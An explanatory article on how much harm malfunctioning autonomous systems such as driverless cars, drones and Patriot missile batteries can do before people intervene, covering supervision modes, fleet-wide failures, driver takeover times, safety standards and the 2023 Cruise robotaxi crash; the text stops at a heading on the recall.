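# How far the harm from malfunctioning autonomous systems spreads before people intervene

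## What limits the damage a malfunctioning machine does before a person steps in?

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a task on its own once someone has switched it on. Examples include household thermostats, self-driving cars, delivery drones, automated insulin pumps and certain weapons. All of them malfunction now and then, which means they behave in ways the operator did not intend. The cause can be a broken part, a software defect or a situation the designers did not provide for. Deliberate attacks such as hacking raise different questions and are excluded here. Research on how much harm follows a malfunction draws on older work about accidents in nuclear plants and aircraft, military studies of autonomous weapons and, more recently, the record of driverless taxi fleets.

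A malfunctioning machine's reach, meaning the people, property and systems it can affect directly while it runs, limits the damage it can do, as does how soon someone notices the fault and stops it. A car, for example, can only hit what is on the road with it. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) wrote in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that current AI can do harm only with the power that people place directly in its control. But even a small machine that misbehaves for a month comes near many people, and ten thousand with the same defect come near many more. The common assumption that the harm stays small therefore depends mostly on people noticing the fault and acting in time.

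Intervention time is the time between a malfunction and the moment a person's action stops the harm, including the time needed to notice, decide and act. It varies widely between machines. If a thermostat fails while a family is away, nobody finds out until they come home, perhaps days later, and the usual damage is a cold house. If a self-driving car steers into the next lane, its passenger may have only a second or two to act, and someone may die.

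Designers limit the damage partly by building in a fallback, which is what a system does when it can no longer perform its task, such as stopping or handing over to a person. In an automated vehicle, the fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip. Companies that run driverless vehicles add remote assistance, in which staff at a distance respond to a vehicle's requests for help without driving it continuously. A fallback can start within a fraction of a second because no person has to notice the fault first, but it starts only if the machine's own checks detect the fault.

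### Hazard, time and control

The fullest treatment of the question comes from military policy. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines damage potential as the damage a failing system could do before a human operator can take corrective action. Damage potential depends on the system's inherent hazard and the time from failure to corrective action. Inherent hazard is the harm that could follow if the machine performs its task wrongly, and it depends on the surroundings as well as the task. A car on a closed track has a lower inherent hazard than the same car among pedestrians, and a toaster has hardly any.

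How long a malfunction continues before a person steps in depends on the form of control. With a human *in* the loop, the machine completes one step and then halts until a person approves the next. An error can still occur, but it cannot repeat without another approval. With a human *on* the loop, the machine keeps going unless a supervisor halts it, so the damage grows until the supervisor sees the problem, understands it and gets a command through. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time, so the failure continues until the task ends or someone comes back to look. The thermostat in the empty house is out of the loop. If the owner can check and adjust it by phone, Scharre notes, it counts as supervised, but only while the owner is looking.

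How much control a steering wheel gives the person in a self-driving car depends on their attention, the car's speed and the traffic. For an inattentive driver in dense traffic at highway speed, Scharre calls the option of grabbing the wheel "merely the illusion of control". In a slow car, an attentive supervisor may not prevent the first collision but could use the wheel to keep the car from continuing through a crowd. On Scharre's account, the person in charge often learns of a failure only after it has happened, so supervision helps most with machines whose failures repeat and much less with those whose first failure is already the worst.

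His comparison of four anti-radar weapons shows how time and area affect the damage. He assumes that all four carry the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit a wrong target only within its narrow field of view. The Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into any radar it finds. Even with a warhead of the same size, it could do more damage than the HARM, because it has more time and a larger area in which to find a wrong target and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can still destroy only one target. A reusable drone that needs a person to authorise each strike would be about as limited as the HARM, whereas a fully autonomous drone could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out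 of missiles, perhaps over thousands of miles.

Both drones were hypothetical, so this is a thought experiment, though it is built around two real weapons. It shows a limit that the everyday examples hide, which is that a machine stops when it runs out of fuel, charge or ammunition, even if nobody intervenes.

### Many machines with one fault

So far this section has considered a single machine, but Scharre's gravest warning is about many machines with the same flaw. A software flaw in one weapon probably exists in every other weapon of that type. A military therefore has to consider what he calls aggregate damage potential, the damage that all the units in operation could do if they failed together. Each weapon can still reach only what it could before, but that no longer limits the total damage.

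Scharre contrasts this with human error, since people are idiosyncratic and thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. The contrast is fair but slightly overstated, because people who share a tool and a training course can also share an error, even if they are unlikely to make it at the same moment. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft after the operator accepted the computer's wrong identification. The Army's investigation, which Scharre cites, faulted the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

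When several machines fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and Scharre calls it a "common-mode" failure. The cause may be software, a cloud service they all depend on, or an outside event. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from grid power, and the backup diesel generators started as planned. Then a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. Thirteen might have been enough if their failures had been independent, but most of them stood on low ground in the path of the same wave.

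### Estimating the chance of a timely intervention

Nobody knows in advance how long it will take someone to correct a failure. Williams and Yampolskiy broke the chance of a timely intervention into four indicators that someone can estimate before a machine goes into service. One of their worked examples is a household robot vacuum.

| Indicator | What it measures | Scale | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
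| Time delay | How long the machine's output takes to have a significant effect | Order of magnitude: seconds, minutes, hours, days | Seconds |
| Observability | How well a person can see the relevant internal state | 0 (complete black box) to 5 (trivially understandable) | 3 |
| Human attention | Monitoring while nothing seems wrong | Hours per day, or the interval between checks | Intermittent, weeks |
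| Correctability | How easily an operator can deal with a failure | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) | 5 |

The indicators depend on one another. A long delay before a machine's outputs take effect does not help if no one is watching, and watching closely reveals little if the machine's workings are hidden. Correctability is high when the operator can switch the machine off without disrupting anything, or when a backup can take over quickly, and low when the larger system cannot run without the machine. Where the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend an added oversight component or a monitoring protocol, unless the effects are trivial. Where correctability is low and the system cannot go offline, they recommend a backup that does not use AI. A driverless car at speed would score badly because its outputs take effect at once and cutting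 its power in traffic creates a new danger.

One paper proposes setting an upper bound on the harm by imagining that an adversary has taken over the component and estimating how much damage that person could do. It predicts that accidents will almost always do much less. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the estimate was a few hundred dollars, covering some overturned furniture and a robot driven down the stairs. A footnote reports that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who was in pain and needed paramedics to get free. The footnote concedes that this was more harm than had been thought possible. The injury was slight, but it exceeded the upper bound for one of the simplest robots people own.

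The harm is harder to estimate when the stakes are higher. An analyst might predict that a faulty cooling component in a nuclear plant would stop output for a day, destroy the reactor core, or cause a meltdown that harms millions, depending on how many backups the analyst assumes will also fail. The scores are rough too. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the vacuum cleaner as only poorly observable but still give it 3 out of 5. Their indicators are more useful as a list of questions than as measurements.

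One scheme grades both the degree of damage and the distance to potential victims. It has four classes of victim: first-party victims are the machine's operators, second-party victims are its users and other staff, third-party victims are unrelated bystanders, and fourth-party victims are people in future generations. How far the harm can extend depends on the energy in the system and on the knowledge gap, which is how far the use of a technology has outpaced people's understanding of it. A low-energy appliance made from familiar parts can do only low damage, reaching no further than its users. Transport counts as medium energy, so even a well-understood vehicle rates medium damage extending to bystanders, and a vehicle with a large knowledge gap rates high damage extending to future generations. The scheme doesn't cover how many people might be harmed, which is the figure that changes most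 when one machine becomes a fleet.

### Tight coupling

Coupling is how directly and quickly a failure in one part of a system affects other parts. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argues that every part of a system can fail, including the procedures and the operators, so designers add safeguards such as alarms and spare components. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures cascade and can bring down part or all of it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built.

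Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in Perrow's words as quoted in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations disarmament institute. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US health agency, stresses that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it has begun. Hospitals are tightly coupled by that test, but most other health care organisations are not. An Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow adds that a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly relative to human thinking.

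Tight coupling and complexity both make it harder to intervene in time, because coupling spreads a failure faster and complexity makes it take longer to understand. Three Mile Island had both problems. By Scharre's account, which follows Perrow's, a leaky seal led to the loss of two cooling pumps, the reactor shut down automatically, a pressure-release valve opened and stuck, and emergency cooling came on, all within 13 seconds. Trained operators responded quickly and kept working throughout, but a repair tag hid the light for a closed cooling valve, and the light for the stuck valve had failed. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck valve after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, and the cleanup cost about a billion dollars. The Ohio reviewer adds that tight coupling raises the odds that an intervention makes matters worse, since the people intervening may have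 misunderstood the problem.

Williams and Yampolskiy use Perrow's two dimensions to rate accident risk as catastrophic for tightly coupled systems with complex interactions and low for loosely coupled systems with simple, linear ones. They rate the risk as medium for dams and railways, which are tightly coupled but linear, and for universities, which are complex but loosely coupled. On this view, a designer can make a machine safer by putting slack between it and whatever depends on it, even if the machine is just as likely to fail. Scharre makes the same point about an operator who approves each weapon launch. Like a circuit breaker in a financial market, the operator stops one bad engagement from leading automatically to the next.

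High reliability theory, which UNIDIR sets beside Perrow's more pessimistic view, holds that careful organisations can run very dangerous technology with extremely few accidents. Its defenders point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The US Navy's submarine safety programme also supports the theory. According to testimony that Scharre quotes, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and has never lost one that the programme certified. Defenders can also reply, as Williams and Yampolskiy report, that an "inevitable" accident hardly matters if the expected wait is longer than the system's working life. That is a good reply for one submarine, but a weaker one for a product with thousands of copies in daily use, because their combined operating time builds up far faster.

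The two schools also disagree about redundancy, which high reliability theorists see as a way to build a reliable system from unreliable components. Theorists in Perrow's tradition see it as a cause of accidents, because every added part can interact with the others and having a backup encourages people to take risks. UNIDIR largely sides with Perrow on autonomous weapons and doubts that a culture of reliability among operators is enough when the machine works mostly outside their view.

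### A simple estimate of the harm

These elements fit into a rough calculation:

*expected harm = number of machines × uses per day × chance of failure per use × harm per failure × days until stopped, plus knock-on harm*

The time someone takes to halt a single misbehaving machine is part of the harm per failure, because halting it sooner reduces the harm from that failure. "Days until stopped" measures the time until someone has removed the defect from every machine or taken the machines out of service. Knock-on harm spreads through coupling to things outside the machines' own reach, and it is separate because it does not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of failures.

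If a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars made 25 trips per car each day, with one failure in every 10,000 trips, it would make 75,000 trips and average 7.5 failures a day. The table gives the expected number of failures, also using hypothetical figures.

| Time until stopped | One car | 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| One day | 0.0025 | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 0.075 | 225 |

One car with this defect would fail on average once in 400 days, and its owner could reasonably think it sound. A fleet of 3,000 such cars, left running for a month, produces 225 failures, even though each car's reach is the same.

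The US Federal Aviation Administration has a method for judging safety problems in fleets of transport aircraft. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) reproduces one of its formulas, which multiplies the rate at which a condition occurs per flight hour by a conditional probability and a severity. According to the report, the agency also considers the fleet's age and how heavily airlines use it, and the results help it decide whether to order mandatory corrective action.

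Scharre applies similar arithmetic to the Patriot. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot batteries, and a Pentagon task force put the possible encounters between the two in the millions. If a Patriot had a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft in each encounter, a rate that sounds safe, the batteries would have hit hundreds of aircraft. They actually shot down two, so their failure rate per encounter was far lower, but Army investigators still found the toll unacceptable.

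The factors in the estimate are not independent, because a larger fleet reveals a defect sooner. At 7.5 failures a day, the first one occurs after about three hours on average. If engineers need, say, ten similar failures to recognise a pattern, the invented fleet produces them in a day and a third, while the single car would take about eleven years. Since ten failures happen in both cases, the fleet's extra harm accumulates afterwards, while people argue over the cause, choose a remedy and get it into every car. The formal route for cars is often a software recall, in which the company files a safety defect with a regulator and fixes it by changing the software, often without taking the vehicle out of service. A staged release instead limits the number of machines exposed to an unknown defect by sending an update to a small share of them first.

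### Where the estimate breaks down

The calculation gives an average, which doesn't show whether failures cluster in time. Scharre, citing a retired Air Force general who spoke on CNN, describes eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, the onboard computers of all eight shut down, and the aircraft narrowly escaped destruction. Every aircraft had the defect from the start, but they failed at the same time because they were flying together when they crossed the line that triggered it.

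Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 3,000 cars fail only when a shared trigger makes them all fail at once, which happens once in 400 days. The average is still 7.5 failures a day, and the estimate for any given hour is still about 0.3. But nothing happens on 399 of those days, and on the remaining day there are 3,000 failures before anyone can respond. An operator who can halt the fleet within an hour would prevent most of the harm if the failures were spread out, but none of the harm from that first wave. Each failure is also likely to do more harm when many cars fail together. One stopped car delays the drivers behind it, while hundreds that stop together can close roads to everybody. The robotaxi stoppages of 2025 and 2026 have made this a practical problem.

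The formula also assumes that harm ends when the machine stops. At Three Mile Island, the automatic shutdown ended the nuclear chain reaction early in the accident, but the core kept producing heat, and the damage came from the failure to supply the constant flow of water it needed. The three running reactors at Fukushima also shut down correctly before the tsunami arrived. In such cases, the number of days until the machine stops is the wrong interval to measure. Similarly, if a driverless car stops as designed but is on a railway crossing, the danger lasts until somebody moves it.

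## Can a human supervisor stop a single machine in time?

To stop a malfunctioning machine, a supervisor has to see a sign that something is wrong, understand it, choose a response and act, and then the machine has to react. A delay in any step delays the ones after it. Time has often passed before the supervisor can do anything, because a fault may not have a visible effect right away. For example, a car with a failed steering sensor may behave normally until the next bend.

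A supervisor needs more than speed to stop a machine in time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), success at catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available intervention works.

### How long a fault allows

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Car engineers estimate this interval for each function, then design the system to detect a fault and react to it within that time.

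Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 120 km/h in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.85 metres on each side. A steering fault then pushes it sideways with a constant acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The sideways distance after *t* seconds is half the acceleration times *t* squared, so the car reaches the lane line after about 0.92 seconds, having travelled 31 metres down the road. If there is traffic in the next lane, a collision is possible from that moment, so the fault-tolerant time interval is 0.92 seconds.

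In an invented example, an electronic monitor takes 0.05 seconds to detect the fault and another 0.2 seconds to cut off the unwanted steering. By then the car has travelled 8 metres and moved about 6 centimetres sideways. Designers rely on electronics to handle such faults because a driver would have to notice the movement, recognise it as a fault and turn the wheel in less than a second.

### How long drivers take

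Psychologists have measured part of this sequence many times, usually in driving simulators where the car drives itself until the person is asked to take over. Takeover time runs from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It is shorter than intervention time because it leaves out any delay before the warning and the time the car needs to respond. Once a driver brakes hard at 120 km/h on a dry road, the car still travels about 70 metres before it stops.

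The largest collection of results is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 metres in 2.72 seconds.

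Zhang and colleagues looked for what made drivers slower by comparing pairs of conditions within the same study, so that differences between experiments would not distort the result.

| Condition | Compared with | Added to the average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning by light or display only | Warning by sound or vibration | 1.41 s |
| More time available before the limit | Less time available | 1.35 s |
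| Using a handheld device | Not using one | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 s |
| No request to take over | A request | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | 0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | No task | 0.29 s |

The figures for visual warnings, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously or getting less involved in other tasks.

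Part of the delay is voluntary. Drivers who have more time use more of it, to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The longest average in the collection, 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that drivers need that long. People under time pressure respond faster but not always better, and several studies found quick responses that involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

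Other features of the experiments make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice speeds them up. An owner whose car rarely asks for help is nearly always as unpractised as a first-time participant. Researchers also left out drivers who never reacted, the people most likely to crash, because they had no takeover time to average. Zhang and colleagues say that their averages cannot show how likely a crash is or how much warning would be safe, since accidents come from the slowest responses.

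Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, compares their results with 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers had reported. The real takeovers took 1.14 seconds on average, with manufacturers' averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road, which probably explains part of the difference from the simulator results. Even so, a driver who first touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds would be too late in the steering example, because the car would already be about 45 centimetres over the line.

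The review also looked at the time budget, which is how long the driver has between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Many experiments use seven seconds, following a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, which found that drivers given seven seconds had a poor grasp of the situation. Researchers have since recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers given 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively, to make their first input. The experimenters recommended 15 seconds, even though drivers responded about as quickly when they had 7.

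Beyond a certain point, warning drivers earlier adds little safety, and they may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favour warning times that adapt to the driver and the road. They also propose measuring the takeover buffer, the time left once the driver has taken control. The buffer should be small but positive, and a negative value means the driver ran out of time.

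Individual response times are skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average. In one experiment, older drivers who were reading when they received a non-urgent request to take over took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, which fitted the averages in the 2019 meta-analysis, about one such driver in 12 would need more than seven seconds and about one in 80 more than ten. This is a rough estimate, and an urgent warning would probably make some of them respond faster.

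### The warning period in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods without the driver's input. Among other conditions, the driver may switch one on only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original rules capped the speed at 60 km/h. The 2023 text permits up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes on its own during an emergency stop.

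When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car may begin its fallback, a minimum risk manoeuvre. As soon as the demand starts, the car must blank any built-in display that the driver is using for something other than driving. This sensible rule doesn't cover handheld phones, which the experiments link to a far longer delay than watching a film hands-free.

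| Interval | Seconds | Metres travelled at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic correction in the steering example | 0.25 | 8 |
| Steering fault until the car reaches the lane line | 0.92 | 31 |
| Average takeover, manufacturers' real cars | 1.14 | 38 |
| Average takeover, 129 studies | 2.72 | 91 |
| Time budget in many experiments | 7 | 233 |
| Minimum wait under UN Regulation 157 | 10 | 333 |
| Slowest average in the 129 studies | 19.79 | 660 |

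Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time and falls in the middle of the range that researchers recommend, so most drivers should be able to take over in time. But this depends on the car continuing to drive itself during those ten seconds. The regulation requires the system to manage all situations while it is active, including failures, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. The ten seconds are therefore useful when the system can predict that it will reach its limit, as with a motorway exit, roadworks or worsening weather. They offer no protection against a fault that the system fails to detect, because it then issues no takeover demand.

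### Credit for a driver who may not be there

Car makers counted on people to intervene long before cars drove themselves. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm). They combine the ratings into a safety integrity level from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

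Controllability can change a hazard's rating a great deal. A failure that could kill and could happen in everyday driving is rated D if fewer than 90% of drivers could be expected to avoid the harm, but only B if at least 99% could. The lower rating lets engineers build the part to a lower standard. This is reasonable in an ordinary car, where a competent driver can press harder on the brake pedal if the power assistance fails, so the assistance need not be as dependable as the brakes themselves.

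Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, objects to extending this credit to cars that drive themselves. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that without a driver, the automation must do everything the driver was expected to do when another part of the car failed. Their examples include holding the car steady after a tyre bursts, pumping the brakes when the anti-lock system cuts out on a slippery surface, and stopping by starlight after the headlights fail at speed. If the automation cannot do these things, the part's original rating no longer holds, even though the part is unchanged.

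The difficulty gets worse when one company adds automation to another company's car. The second company may not have seen the analysis behind the original ratings, and then has to guess which failures the car's designers expected a driver to handle. Koopman and his co-authors recommend obtaining or reconstructing those assumptions. If that is impossible, they recommend that the design team analyse how each component could fail and assume that any defect already seen in comparable production cars could happen again. Such defects have included uncommanded acceleration and a drivetrain that reported the opposite of the car's actual direction.

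Their argument shows that somebody has to demonstrate the automation's capability before claiming credit for it. It does not show that automation must do worse than a driver, since software is never distracted by a phone and can brake sooner than any person. The standard's history supports their argument. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the standard was written for conventional cars with human drivers and for systems such as airbags and stability control.

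*Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that suppliers of parts with no role in automated driving must meet stricter requirements when those parts go into an automated car, even though the parts work and fail exactly as before. This raises development costs and makes the parts harder to reuse. The objection is understandable, but on Koopman's view part of the extra cost comes from replacing work that drivers used to do for free.

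The same doubt applies, less obviously, to a driver who is still in the seat. The controllability rating depends on how many drivers in a hundred would cope, so the slowest drivers in the takeover experiments matter more than the average. The rating is based on the assumption that drivers can intervene, but a driver holding a phone may not be able to.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Lack of time has been the main problem so far, but supervision can also fail when people are at their posts, paying attention and authorised to hold fire. This happened in Iraq, where two Patriot shootdowns killed three friendly airmen within a fortnight.

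In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew's screens showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

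The board found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq, so an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The crew had trained mainly on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. Their battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have corrected what they saw on the screen. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

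A minute is more than 20 times the average takeover time in the driving experiments, so the crew did not need to react faster. They needed a reason to doubt the computer, and almost everything they could see matched what it showed. Waiting was the right decision, but it could have killed them if the screen had been correct.

Machine speed played a larger part on 2 April, when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. Scharre writes in his later book *Army of None* that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew had kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard. When headquarters told them to make the launchers ready, the system was still in automatic firing mode, and it fired without an order to do so. The people in charge could have stopped the launch, but they did not realise that making the launchers ready would let the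 system fire on its own.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that Patriot's identification equipment had worked poorly and that batteries could not combine their own data with information from other sensors. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack, when hesitation would be fatal, but not Iraq, where there were few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. Simply adding a person to approve each launch would not have saved the Tornado. The panel called for more control by the operators, along with the software, displays and training to make that control effective.

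### Where supervision works

Supervision is still useful, because many failures give people time to see the problem and correct it, which the Patriot crews lacked. If the car in the steering example drifted sideways at a steady 10 centimetres per second, it would take 8.5 seconds to reach the lane line, about three times the average takeover time. A driver who was watching the road would see the drift and correct it with a small turn of the wheel, as drivers do all the time in ordinary cars, but the drift would still be dangerous if the driver were asleep.

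In medicine, supervisors sometimes have more time and better evidence. Gaube and colleagues describe software that highlights possible bleeding in a brain scan. A radiologist can check the highlighted area against the scan itself, which is independent of the software's conclusion, and easily correct the report before anyone treats the patient. But bleeding in the brain is urgent, so the radiologist has limited time, and a missed bleed is harder to catch than a false alarm if doctors look only at the scans the software has flagged. Gaube and colleagues also describe slower forms of oversight, in which developers study results over days or weeks and retrain a system whose accuracy has slipped. Retraining can prevent further errors, but it does not help patients the system has already misdiagnosed.

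Some of the most useful supervision happens before the machine starts. Scharre counts the ability to predict where a system will fail as part of controlling it, because an operator who knows its limits can keep it out of situations it cannot handle. UN Regulation 157 applies this idea by restricting automated driving to motorways. Fewer hazards there leave the driver only a second to act, and more of the remaining problems, such as an approaching exit, give a driver who is reading enough time to take the wheel.

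## Is coming to a stop a safe response to failure?

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct a fault, so its automated fallback has to handle the first seconds alone. The car must first detect that it cannot continue. Its computers check one another, compare the readings of different sensors and watch for conditions outside the operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather the engineers designed the car for). A collision is also a reason to stop. The software then chooses and carries out a manoeuvre based on what still works and where the car is. Once stopped, the car switches on its hazard lights and contacts remote assistance, whose staff can speak to the passengers or send a crew.

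| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Following traffic may hit the car |
| Pull over to the kerb or shoulder | Brakes, steering and a view of the space beside the car | The car may hit someone on the way |
| Drive to a parking place or off the motorway | Almost everything, possibly for several minutes | The fault may get worse during the drive |

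A safer stopping place usually takes longer to reach, and the car has to drive there with a fault that its software may not have fully diagnosed.

### Who performs the fallback

SAE J3016, the standard classification of driving automation, has six levels. They differ partly in who has to act when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
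| 0 to 2 | The driver, with assistance at most | The driver |
| 3 | The system, under limited conditions | A person in the seat, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, under limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

At levels 4 and 5, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even if everyone in the car is asleep. Level 3 is awkward because it depends on a person who has been free to do something else. J3016 does not require a level 3 system to stop the car if that person fails to respond, but UN Regulation 157 does. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) divides responsibility more simply, holding the driver responsible for unforeseen situations up to level 2 and the vehicle responsible above it.

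The automation level describes how the designers divided the work between the driver and the system. It does not measure how well the system does its share, so a car with a poor fallback can still be level 4.

### Shutting down or carrying on

A fail-safe machine becomes safe by shutting down. For example, air pressure in a train's brake pipe keeps the brakes released, so a burst pipe applies them. Shutting down is less useful in a moving car, because if the steering loses power halfway round a bend, the car leaves the road.

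A fail-operational machine keeps enough function to finish safely after a failure. For a driverless car, that means a second way to steer and brake, a second power supply, and enough working sensors and computers to guide the car until it stops. No driver can take over, so the manufacturer has to supply all of this hardware.

Two computers are often not enough, because a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong. Designers therefore either add a third and use the majority result, or build two units that each contain a checking computer. Every extra unit adds weight, wiring, power consumption and another part that can break, so a car with duplicate hardware needs repairs more often, even though it is less likely to lose control.

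The safety that duplicates add depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a steering computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the car needs one minute to reach the kerb. The chance that an independent backup also fails during that minute is about one in 600,000, so the car would lose both about once in six billion hours. But if 1% of failures disable both computers, perhaps because they run the same software, the car loses its steering about once in a million hours, which is 6,000 times as often. A backup with different software and a separate power supply removes some of these common causes, but it costs more to develop than a copy.

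Many designs combine the two approaches. Marko and colleagues describe a fallback state in which the vehicle either stops using an unsafe function or uses it only where an error would do no harm. For example, a car that has lost one of its long-range sensors might continue slowly to a side street and shut down there.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The best-known failure of a fallback involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in traffic. A human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane.

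A Cruise robotaxi moved to the right and braked hard but still hit a pedestrian, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. It stopped with her beneath it and should have stayed there. But the software had classified the impact as a side collision, after which it would usually pull over out of traffic, so the car moved forward again and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), by Philip Koopman, records that the car came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

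California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the car reached a top speed of 7 mph during the drag. If the car sped up and slowed down evenly, the drag lasted about four seconds.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent identified three errors that kept the car from making an emergency stop (Carrier Management, 2024). The software failed to detect where the woman was, and it misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and the car's own position. Exponent found that the software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

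Koopman is more critical of what the robotaxi did before it hit her. He argues that it could have avoided the impact in several ways, but that its software could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be struck. This is compatible with Exponent's finding, because software can track two objects accurately without predicting that they will collide. After the first impact the software lost track of the woman, and when it planned the pullover it no longer took into account that the car had just run over someone.

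Remote staff did not prevent the drag. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a reconstruction based on the commissioned reports, Koopman writes that the remote assistance contractors seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Cruise's own crisis team, however, had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise met regulators on 3 October, but it did not tell some of them about the dragging in its early communications, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state said the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

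Most of the public information about the crash comes from Cruise or from firms it paid. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out that the law firm Quinn Emanuel has both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that its report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two companies (Smith, 2024). That is a good reason to be careful with the report's account of which executives knew what. The technical findings are easier to trust because they damaged the company that paid for them.

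### The recall

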